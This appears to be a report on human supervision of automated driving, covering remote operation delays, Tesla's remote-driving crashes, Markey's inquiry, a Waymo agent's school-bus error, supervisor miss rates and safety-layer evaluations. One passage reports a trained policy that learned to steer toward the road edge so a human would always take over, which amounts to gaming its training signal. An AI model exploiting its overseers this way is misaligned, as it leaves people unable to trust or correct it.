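*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. No single limit can suit every speed, since a car moving at 2 mph covers only 27 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that specifies what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

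### How delay affects the person driving

A faster network removes only part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a trial of remote driving over a 5G mobile network. In about 250 seconds of steering data, the car's response lagged the operator's steering by up to 0.75 seconds, including the time the steering system itself needed. From this short recording, the researchers judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, though they did not measure a threshold for crashes. At 20 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres in 0.75 seconds.

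People can partly compensate for communication delay by slowing down. In an experiment with a remotely driven mobile robot, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that participants drove more slowly as the delay increased, but also less accurately. The effect sizes were 0.67 for speed and 0.81 for error, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Past a certain delay, participants compensated less well and their performance kept getting worse. Judging by the published statistics, there were only ten participants, and a small robot handles differently from a car, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

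A delay that keeps changing is harder to handle than a small, steady one, according to earlier work that *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites. This may be because a driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early if the delay is always 0.2 seconds. If it jumps between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, the same habit makes the car turn too early at one bend and too late at the next. An average can therefore hide the changes in delay that make driving hardest.

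Remote drivers make mistakes on real streets too. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses remote driving in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. It classifies 183 interventions by the safety driver that were due to the remote driver's performance. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count without the distance driven, but it shows that a person in the car with working controls could correct remote drivers' mistakes in city traffic.

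### Joining a scene late

Even with a perfect connection, a remote operator won't have seen what happened before they connected. If a child walked behind a parked van ten seconds earlier, the current video may show only the van. The operator also may not know why the ADS stopped. A shadow may have caused an error, or the ADS may have correctly detected something that is hard to see on a screen.

Remote staff also cannot feel what the vehicle is doing. When a wheel begins to climb a kerb, a person in the seat can feel it, but a remote driver may see only a slight tilt in the video.

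A useful interface would replay the seconds before the stop and mark the objects that the ADS has detected. If someone is in the car, the operator could ask them what is in front of it. A stationary car on a quiet street can usually wait while the operator does this, but either form of remote help is too slow when a car is about to hit something, so neither can replace a safety driver who corrects sudden errors.

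### When the connection fails

If the connection fails during remote driving, the vehicle loses its driver. It must detect the loss quickly and either stop or return control to the ADS. A car travelling at 10 mph covers 2.2 metres if it takes half a second to detect the failure, and another 3.3 metres if it then brakes gently at 3 m/s². Returning control to the ADS may not work, because the remote driver took over when the ADS couldn't proceed. Tesla says it checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, but it didn't explain in its reply to Markey what a car does if the connection fails mid-manoeuvre.

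During remote assistance, the ADS is still driving, so it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stop if they lose the connection while an agent is helping. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by leaving the freeway.

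Markey's office objects that these plans assume a vehicle can reach a safe place without the advice it has just requested. The objection is strongest when the vehicle requests help because it can't interpret the road ahead. It may then be able to stop but not pull over, and stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Many cars can also stop at once and overload the people meant to help them, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

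### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes as confidential. It then released all 17, and the ADS was not at fault in most of them, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Two had happened under remote control. Tesla has since reported three more:

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | People in the car |
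|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph (13 km/h) | Safety monitor, no passengers |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) | Safety monitor, no passengers |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) | Unclear |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | No passengers |
| August 2026, Austin | Rubbish container | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | No passengers |

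Before the first crash, the automated driving system would not move the car forward, and the safety monitor asked for help. According to Tesla's description in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, the remote driver gradually accelerated, turned left and drove into a fence. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital.

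NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) contains Tesla's account of the January crash. The monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote driver took over while the car was stationary. The remote driver then drove straight ahead into the barricade, scraping the car's front left wing and tyre.

In Houston, a Tesla Robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end street. According to Tesla's report, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope with remote support and hit a "hidden tree stump" as the operator continued trying to recover it. The wording leaves some doubt about who drove onto the slope, but Electrek concludes that a person was driving because Tesla entered "Remote" as the type of driver, which it had not done in any earlier report.

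The two August crashes happened in tight spaces. In Dallas the car was passing between a concrete mixer and the SUV, and in Austin the car was in an alley between a utility pole and the container, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises Electrek's reporting.

All five speeds were below the 10 mph limit that Tesla described in March 2026. The limit reduces the force of a collision but doesn't help the operator see a fence. Delay alone doesn't explain the slower crashes well, because in 0.3 seconds a car moves only about 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. The operators in Dallas and in the Austin alley more likely misjudged the space beside the car, and the one in Houston probably couldn't see the stump. A shorter delay would have helped more at 9 mph, where a car moves 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds.

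The later crashes happened at lower speeds, but three crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's operators had become more careful. The narrow spaces would have made anyone slow down.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often remote driving ends in a crash, because the company doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely. Successful interventions produce no crash reports, so every remote intervention in those reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post critical of Tesla, counted five remote-driving crashes in November 2026, out of 43 Robotaxi crashes. It found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Remote staff at those two companies advise cars instead of driving them, so the comparison doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes.

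According to Motorhead, Tesla marked the ADS as "verified engaged" in its reports on all five crashes, although a person was driving, and did not mark a remote operator in two of them. Anyone who counts crashes from these fields alone would wrongly attribute the person's driving to the ADS.

### Why the monitor did not prevent contact

Published accounts disagree on where the monitors sat in the first two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel. When the service started in June 2025, Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) described an observer "in the front seat", which could mean either side. In its account of the January crash, Tesla says only that a monitor was present.

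The official record of that crash lists the type of driver or operator as "None". This is weak evidence that no monitor was in the driver's seat, because the same entry leaves out the remote driver. The monitors' positions in these two crashes remain uncertain.

The position matters because a person in the passenger seat can't reach the brake pedal. They might be able to press a stop button or shout to the operator, but a shouted warning has to cross the network before the operator can respond. At 9 mph, a monitor with a brake pedal who reacted in one second would have had to recognise the danger about 5 metres before the barricade. A monitor who had to persuade a remote driver to brake would have had to recognise it from farther away.

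If the monitors did have a wheel and pedals, it is unclear why they didn't use them. They had asked for help and may have assumed that the operator could see the obstacle. They may also have been unsure whether they were allowed to interrupt. The safety drivers in Las Vegas overrode remote drivers many times, so people on board can intervene when they have the controls and know that correcting the remote driver is their job.

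A company that combines remote driving with a monitor should therefore give the monitor a brake that overrides the remote driver. The monitor should also confirm that the path is clear before the car moves, as the look-out does on a closed site.

### What companies told Markey

Markey asked each company for details of its remote staff and published his office's findings on 31 March 2026. The one-way delays below come from the companies' letters and later correspondence with his office:

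| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Where they work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | Usually 0.10–0.14 s; worst case 0.5 s |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 0.30 s from the vehicle, 0.08 s back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 0.20 s |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
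| Waymo | No, apart from an unused recovery tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 0.15 s within the US, 0.25 s from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | Worst case 0.33 s |

These figures are hard to compare because Waymo gives medians, Zoox gives a worst case, and the companies may not all include the time needed to compress and display video. Motional's figures add up to 0.38 seconds for a round trip, while doubling Waymo's one-way delay from abroad would give half a second.

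Waymo's recovery tool is for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States could move the car forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving because the agent, rather than the ADS, decides that the car should move, but the agent can't steer freely. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

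### Waymo's staff abroad

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's agents work overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo later wrote that about half of them are in the Philippines. It was the only one of the seven companies to use staff abroad.

Markey argues that distance makes communication less reliable. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more, and that its two American centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles (1,600 km) apart. But distance does set a minimum delay. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes at least 0.055 seconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km between San Francisco and the Philippines. This is about half of the extra tenth of a second that Waymo reports. The extra delay would be a serious drawback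 for remote driving, but it makes little difference when a stationary car waits several seconds for an answer.

Another concern is how well the agents know American roads. Waymo requires those in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in local US road rules, but it doesn't require an American licence. A team based entirely in the United States handles complex emergencies.

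Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. China's guidance requires one for every three. Waymo can use so few agents only because they answer occasional questions and do not supervise the cars.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help, but Waymo's other figures can be used to calculate an upper limit on the time its agents spend per trip. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, during which Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips. If the agents never paused, they could spend at most about one minute and 46 seconds per trip on average. The actual average must be lower because a company needs spare staff for busy periods.

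Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading because the ADS resolves most of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason not to judge the cars by requests alone, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of answers that changed what a car did, which Markey had also asked about. Motional did publish one trend. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. The software may have improved at passing obstacles, but a falling share doesn't show that total interactions fell.

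Markey also asked for details of crashes and near misses in which remote staff had played a part. Motional said there had been none. Tesla did not address the question in its reply, although two of its cars had already crashed under remote control. Waymo declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance can fail even when the ADS sends the operator the right question. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that approached a school bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The bus was on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on such a road. The car was part of a commercial driverless service, not on a test run,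 and nobody was inside.

The car stopped and sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan to check whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

Markey's office suggests that a slow connection might have given the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the request. The agent was not overseas, so overseas staffing did not cause this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

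The incident does support another of Markey's criticisms. All seven companies had assured him that their systems would reject dangerous advice. An ADS can check a suggested path for pedestrians and other vehicles, but checking the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure is much harder. It would be safer for the car to stay stopped and send the question to another agent if its own cameras still indicated a flashing school bus. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily behind ordinary buses, but a short delay matters little compared with the danger to a child crossing the road.

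The NTSB is also investigating other cases in Austin, but its preliminary account describes a wrong answer from a remote agent only for 12 January. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December, a month before the agent's mistake. Better answers from remote staff would therefore probably not have prevented all of the violations, particularly if the ADS failed to recognise a stopped school bus and never requested help.

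## How much safety does human supervision guarantee during a test?

A company that tests a learned policy on public roads exposes other people to the policy's mistakes. The usual justification is that the vehicle and its supervisor together endanger others no more than an ordinary car with a human driver does. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), a defence of road testing, compares the risk of testing to that of pizza delivery, which people tolerate even though it brings society little benefit. Templeton roughly estimates that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, one injury crash per 2 million miles and one pedestrian death per 600 million miles.

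Supervision may bring a test vehicle up to that standard, but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome depends on how often the policy fails and how often the supervisor misses a failure, and supervisors can miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer.

### Failures and misses

The basic relation is

harmful failures per mile = policy failures per mile × share of failures that the supervisor doesn't correct

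A policy failure is any action or omission by the policy that would cause harm if nobody corrected it. A supervisor can leave a failure uncorrected by not noticing it, reacting too late or doing the wrong thing.

A road test can become more dangerous as the policy improves, because the safety driver may become complacent. Suppose an early policy fails once per 100 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000, which gives one harmful failure per 100,000 miles. After more training, the policy fails only once per 10,000 miles, but the complacent driver now misses one failure in 5. Harmful failures then happen once per 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

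These illustrative numbers show that a better policy can make a test more dangerous, but not that it usually does. If the driver had missed one failure in 20, harmful failures would have fallen to one per 200,000 miles. At one miss in 10, their rate would have stayed the same.

The missed share can also rise while the driver stays attentive, because some failures develop too fast for anyone to correct. Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous errors per 10,000 miles. Of these, 99 are slow, and the driver misses one slow error in 1,000. The other is a sudden swerve, which the driver fails to correct half the time. These errors cause about 0.6 harmful failures per 10,000 miles. If engineers eliminate all the slow errors, the policy again fails 100 times less often, but 0.5 harmful failures remain. A prediction that assumed a constant average miss rate would have been 0.006.

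The relation leaves out the harm that supervisors themselves cause, for example by braking hard for no reason in front of another car. A fair comparison with an ordinary car has to include this harm.

### Measuring both rates

To count policy failures from a takeover log, engineers have to replay the takeovers in a simulator to exclude those that weren't needed, and review the driving between takeovers to find failures that aren't in the log.

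A supervisor's miss rate is harder to measure, because on the road each miss may injure someone. Templeton suggests testing people in simulators or on the road to find out whether they miss one incident in 100, 1,000 or 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would require drivers to catch about 3,000 faults without missing any. This is feasible in a simulator, which can produce a fault every few minutes, but the result may not apply to a car that rarely fails.

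A test of drivers supervising the better policy in the example would need faults to be as rare as they are on the road, about one every 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), that is one fault every 400 hours, so a test with only 50 faults would take 20,000 hours. If drivers missed ten of the 50, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 34%. A company can therefore measure how well its drivers catch failures when failures are frequent, but must largely infer it when they are rare.

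### What a safety case for road testing has to show

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a safety case for the vehicle and its supervisor as one system. It has to establish three things:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor deals with failures adequately.
3. The policy fails in ways, and at a rate, that a person can supervise.

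Recordings of where drivers look can support the first claim, and closed-course exercises with deliberate faults can support the second. To support the third, a company would need a list of the policy's known failures, how often each occurs and how much time each leaves to respond, because driver training can't make up for a failure that leaves 0.3 seconds.

Koopman and Osyk expect the main danger to change as the policy matures:

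| How often the policy fails | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Dangerously, every few seconds | The software isn't ready for public roads |
| Moderately often | The supervisor is alert, but must respond correctly and eventually tires |
| Infrequently | The supervisor loses focus while failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
| Very infrequently, usually with an alert | The alert may not come early enough |
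| Almost never | It is hard to tell how well the supervisor would respond |

The paper calls the third stage the "valley of degraded supervision". Its curves are hypothetical, so it gives no failure rate at which the valley begins or ends, but its practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figure. It advises companies to revise their safety case as the policy improves, and to make supervision stricter when the policy goes from immature to moderately mature. Uber instead reduced supervision in 2017, when it took the co-drivers out of its cars.

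Templeton also suspects that there is a "valley of danger", but he disagrees that software can be too poor to test with a safety driver. He compares poor software to cruise control, which drivers use safely even though it needs frequent correction. The comparison is weak for a learned policy that steers, because cruise control fails in a few familiar ways, mostly by not slowing down, while an immature policy may swerve without warning. His argument applies much better to Kendall and colleagues' car, which drove at up to 10 km/h on a private road, than to a car in city traffic.

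In a later work, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk*, Koopman and Widen argue that it isn't enough for the total risk to be no worse than a human driver's, partly because a vehicle can shift risk onto vulnerable people. Templeton's figures illustrate this. He estimates one death of any kind per 80 million miles, so pedestrians account for about 13% of deaths. If test vehicles killed people at the same overall rate but half of the victims were pedestrians, pedestrians would die almost four times as often as they do now. The people inside the vehicles would be safer, and the total would look acceptable.

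Developers have also looked for ways to decide what is safe enough. According to RAND's *Safe Enough*, Uber's self-driving division asked the research organisation in summer 2019 for help understanding how to establish that automated vehicles are acceptably safe, and which approaches appeal to different groups. In summer 2017, shortly before it began sending safety drivers out alone, the division had already asked RAND for material on measuring safety. That research concerned automated vehicles in general, so it doesn't answer Koopman and Osyk's question about supervisors. In Britain, some road trials have used a safety case framework from Zenzic, which coordinates work on self-driving vehicles. The framework also informed PAS 1881, a British guide to assuring trial safety.

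### A theorem about supervised training

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, offer what looks like a firmer assurance. In their method, HACO, a person watches a policy drive in a simulator and takes over when necessary, and the policy learns from the corrections. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the risk during training:

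V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [ε + κ + K′ × γε²/(1 − γ)]

- V is the expected number of unsafe steps while the person and the policy share control, with later steps counting for less. The paper calls it a cumulative probability, but it can exceed 1.
- γ is the discount factor. In the experiments it was 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) was 100. At about ten steps a second, V covers roughly the next ten seconds.
- ε, the action error, is the highest probability, in any situation, that the person's own action is unsafe.
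- κ, the intervention error, limits the chance that the person lets an unsafe action of the policy pass.
- K′, the tolerance, is the size of the range of actions that the person accepts in the situation where they are most permissive.

The proof compares shared control with an imaginary drive in which the person is in control throughout. In the imaginary drive, each step is unsafe with probability at most ε, so the total is at most ε/(1 − γ). Under shared control, all the extra risk comes from policy actions that the person accepts, since during takeovers the person drives just as in the imaginary drive. An accepted action may be unsafe immediately, which κ covers, or lead to a situation in which the person later makes a mistake, which the K′ term covers.

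The published proof has two flaws. First, the line before the result has ε where the theorem has ε², and nothing justifies the change. If ε is 0.0001, κ is 0.001 and K′ is 1, the theorem gives a limit of 0.11, but that line gives 1.1. Second, κ measures the size of the range of dangerous actions the person would accept, not how often the policy chooses them. If that range were tiny, κ would be small even for a policy that always chose from it and so failed at every step.

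A simpler argument avoids both problems and does not need K′. Let κ be the probability that the policy chooses an unsafe action and the person accepts it. A step is unsafe only if this happens or the person makes a mistake after taking over, so the chance of an unsafe step is at most ε + κ. V is therefore at most (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), which is again 0.11 in the example.

This version also shows that the theorem adds little. Here κ is the product of policy failures and missed corrections, counted per step instead of per mile, and ε represents the supervisor's own mistakes. The limit is useful only with evidence that both numbers are small.

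### Tired drivers and fast failures

The assumption about κ has to hold in every situation throughout the drive, and a tired driver undermines it. After half an hour on a quiet road, a driver may miss failures they would have caught in the first minute. While the driver is looking away, supervision prevents no failures, so κ equals the policy's own failure rate.

When a failure is fast, the driver may respond too late. In the theorem, the person judges each action before it takes effect, but on a road, the driver sees the car swerve only after the command has reached the wheels. Google's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert, about eight of HACO's steps, and by then there may be no safe action left. Since ε must cover every situation, including a pedestrian two metres ahead of a fast car, it can't be small either.

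Li, Peng and Zhou recognise that a person usually takes over some time after a faulty action, and so may interrupt the policy when it is already correcting itself. They adjusted the training penalty to allow for this, but the theorem does not account for the delay.

Their evidence comes entirely from simulators. In the main experiment, repeated three times, training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for more than a quarter of the steps. There were 30 collisions on average, compared with about 2,770 for a policy that learned to drive about as well without a supervisor. Most of this difference comes from faster learning, since the unsupervised policy needed a million steps. Supervision reduced collisions per step by a factor of less than three.

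Thirty collisions in 50 minutes is one every 100 seconds, even with a person's hands on the wheel. The simulated roads were full of obstacles and the policy started with no driving skill, so this rate can't be used to predict collisions on a real road. But it is far too high for a road test. At 25 mph and ten steps a second, one injury crash per 2 million miles is one in nearly 3 billion steps.

Training can even make a policy depend on its human supervisor to prevent failures. In one experiment without a penalty for takeovers, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, where the human would always take over. Without a human, it kept driving off the road.

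### Software that checks the policy

Companies can reduce the supervisor's burden by adding software that checks the policy's decisions. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, who worked for Toyota's Woven Planet, did this with a learned planner, a policy that proposes a path and speeds for the next few seconds. A set of hand-written rules, the fallback layer, checks whether each proposal:

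- is physically possible and free of violent movements;
- obeys stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stays on the drivable surface;
- keeps enough distance from where other road users will probably be.

If the proposal fails a check, the software generates several simple alternatives, including an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and follows the remaining one closest to the planner's proposal.

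The researchers trained the planner on 300 hours of human driving and tested it in simulation on scenes from another 80 hours:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback layer prevented 95% of the collisions but made the driving more hesitant. It still left 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles. Templeton estimates that crashes reported to the police occur once every 500,000 miles. To match that rate, a safety driver could miss no more than one failure in 2,300. The comparison is rough because the simulation counted a gap of less than 5 centimetres as a collision.

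On the road, the car drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers. The fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the safety drivers took over. At the simulated collision rate, even an unsupervised car would have averaged fewer than one collision over 150 miles, so the road test was too short to confirm the result.

The fallback layer kept simulated collisions low for planners with less than 50 hours of training data, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that it makes even immature planners safe to deploy. In one simulated case, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback layer couldn't maintain a comfortable distance. An immature planner would probably get into such positions more often.

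*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system built by Motional. Hand-written software generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories (paths with speeds), from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter accepts a trajectory only if the car will still have a way to avoid a collision after completing the first part of it. This guarantee holds as long as other road users behave as the filter assumes. A neural network, trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving, then picks the accepted trajectory most like an expert's.

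DriveIRL drove in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, among cars that cut in or braked abruptly. However, the safety driver had to take over multiple times, according to *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company. Sometimes none of the trajectories the software generated were appropriate, so the neural network had no good ones to choose from.

TreeIRL generates better options by searching through sequences of speed changes in half-second steps, up to eight seconds ahead, and concentrating on those with good predicted outcomes. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most humanlike of the resulting trajectories. The search heavily penalises predicted collisions but doesn't rule them out, so it provides less assurance of safety than a strict filter. The planner also controls only the car's speed along the lane. Its evaluation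 included more than 500 miles of driving in the Las Vegas area, far too few to establish a rate of serious crashes.

A safety filter's guarantee covers only the hazards its designers included. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* describes a filter for a miniature racing car that accepts a command only if the car can still reach a state known to be safe. The proof depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and considers only the track's edges, so the filter would not stop the car for a pedestrian.

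Other protections rely less on the policy's perception of the road. Emergency braking with its own sensors can stop a car whose main software has misjudged a pedestrian, as Volvo's system might have done in Tempe if Uber hadn't switched it off. A speed limiter works even if no sensor detects the pedestrian, and gives the safety driver more time to react. Restricting the route keeps the car away from junctions where engineers know the policy fails, though it doesn't help with failures they haven't discovered.

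### Why layers can fail together

Suppose a rule-based check misses one policy failure in 100, and the safety driver also misses one in 100. It is tempting to multiply these figures and conclude that both miss only one in 10,000. This is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the check doesn't make a miss by the driver any more likely. The general formula is

chance that both miss = chance that the check misses × chance that the driver misses when the check has missed

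Suppose half of the check's misses involve pedestrians in dark clothing on unlit roads, whom the driver doesn't see in time either. The driver then misses about half of the failures that get past the check. About one failure in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many as multiplying the two miss rates would give.

The software layers in SafetyNet are especially likely to fail together, because the planner and the fallback layer use the same perception system. If that system doesn't detect a pedestrian, the planner plans to drive on and the fallback layer doesn't intervene. Adding more rules doesn't help, because every rule uses the same list of objects. TreeIRL has the same weakness, because its search and its neural network share perception and predictions.

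A safety driver sees the road without relying on the car's sensors, so the driver and the car are less likely to fail at the same time. Templeton expects their errors to be "reasonably independent". He adds that drivers may be more careful in complex situations, where the car is more likely to fail. That is plausible at a busy junction, but in Tempe the software and the driver both failed on a quiet road. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that some failures are "neither random nor independent", which undermines statistical arguments from road testing that assume random, independent failures.

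The layers can also affect one another. In simulation, SafetyNet's fallback layer reduced collisions by a factor of 20. If the car's smoother driving made a safety driver miss one failure in 50 instead of one in 1,000 (again, illustrative rates), the 20-fold increase in the miss rate would cancel that benefit. The failures that get past the fallback layer's check are also likely to be silent.

Templeton suggests having the car make a sound whenever it ignores something it believes to be a false detection. This would tell the driver that the software is unsure. It could also encourage drivers to look away until they hear a sound, a risk that Templeton acknowledges for warning systems in general.

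Without evidence about how often the layers fail together, a company can claim only that the combination misses no more failures than its best layer does alone. In the example, that means at most one failure in 100, not one in 10,000. Even this claim assumes that adding a layer doesn't make the others worse. Engineers could get better evidence on a closed course by deleting a dummy pedestrian from the software's list of objects and recording whether the emergency brakes or the safety driver still stops the car.

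## What evidence justifies removing the safety driver?

Miles driven with a safety driver show how the automated driving system (ADS) and the driver perform together. To justify removing the driver, a company needs evidence about the ADS alone. Suppose supervised cars injure someone once every 2 million miles, and their safety drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous failures. Without the drivers, the same cars would injure someone every 20,000 miles. The supervised record would look the same if the drivers had never corrected anything and the ADS alone injured someone once every 2 million miles.

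### Replaying a takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Google, whose project later became Waymo, used an early form of it to check which of its test drivers' takeovers had prevented a collision. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company replayed takeovers from 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019:

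1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, the simulator replaces that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
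4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

Waymo ran the software version that had been in the car at the time. Engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve the newest version, so its results would have been misleadingly good.

The supervised cars had 19 contacts on the road, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In the replays, another 27 contacts occurred where a safety driver had taken over. The ADS alone would therefore have had about 46 contacts, or one every 133,000 miles, compared with one every 321,000 miles under supervision. Seven of the 46 were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those seven reached that severity only in simulation.

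Waymo found that none of the contacts, actual or simulated, would be expected to cause severe injuries, and that nearly all involved a mistake by another road user. These findings are about Waymo's own cars and depend on proprietary models of human behaviour that outsiders can't rerun.

### What the replay assumes about other people

Schwall and colleagues give an example of why the models are necessary. An ADS starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains the car's speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a replay where the ADS does slow down, the car behind would repeat its recorded motion and hit it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

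The result then depends on how quickly the simulated driver reacts. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 18 metres apart, and the front car makes an emergency stop. If the second driver brakes just as hard after one second, the cars stop 3 metres apart. If the driver takes one and a half seconds to react, the second car hits the first at about 28 km/h. Waymo's published results used a single response for each situation. A better method would try many reaction times and report a probability of collision, which Schwall and colleagues mention as a possible improvement.

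Some assumptions make the ADS's results look worse. In one replay, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo stopped completely, and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h) because the analysts assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react. Other assumptions make the results look better, since a simulated driver who reacts normally avoids collisions that a distracted one would not.

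The replay covers only a few seconds and doesn't model a second impact after the first. It also leaves out errors that the safety driver missed and that had no consequences.

A simulator is useful only if its simulated car behaves like the real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checked this by driving on closed courses, for example by comparing real hard braking with simulated hard braking. Waymo did not think either simulation or driving alone could provide enough information to decide confidently that a vehicle was ready.

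Waymo's cars have driven tens of millions of miles without supervision, according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*. No safety driver could have hidden a failure during those miles by intervening, so Waymo now depends less on replays to estimate how its ADS performs alone. A company about to remove its first safety drivers has no such record.

### Why disengagement rates mislead

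The distance between disengagements depends heavily on what a company tells its drivers, although it looks like a simpler measure of the ADS. Suppose two companies test identical software on the same roads for 100,000 miles each. In each test, the software gets into 200 situations that look risky, ten of which would end in a collision if nobody acted. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, while Company B tells them to take over only to prevent a collision.

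| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per takeover | 500 | 5,000 |
| Collisions on the road | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions in the replayed takeovers | 10 | 9 |
| Estimated collisions for the ADS alone | 10 | 10 |

Companies A and B use the same software, but B's appears ten times better, even though B had the only real collision. Accurate replays of the takeovers remove this difference. Replays with errors would make company A look worse, because a faulty model could wrongly classify its harmless takeovers as collisions, and A has 190 of them while B has only 11.

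A raw count of disengagements means little, as Waymo's data show. Schwall and colleagues counted a disengagement every time automated driving ended, and more than 99.9% of these would not have led to contact. If that share applies to the 2019 data, Waymo's cars had more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

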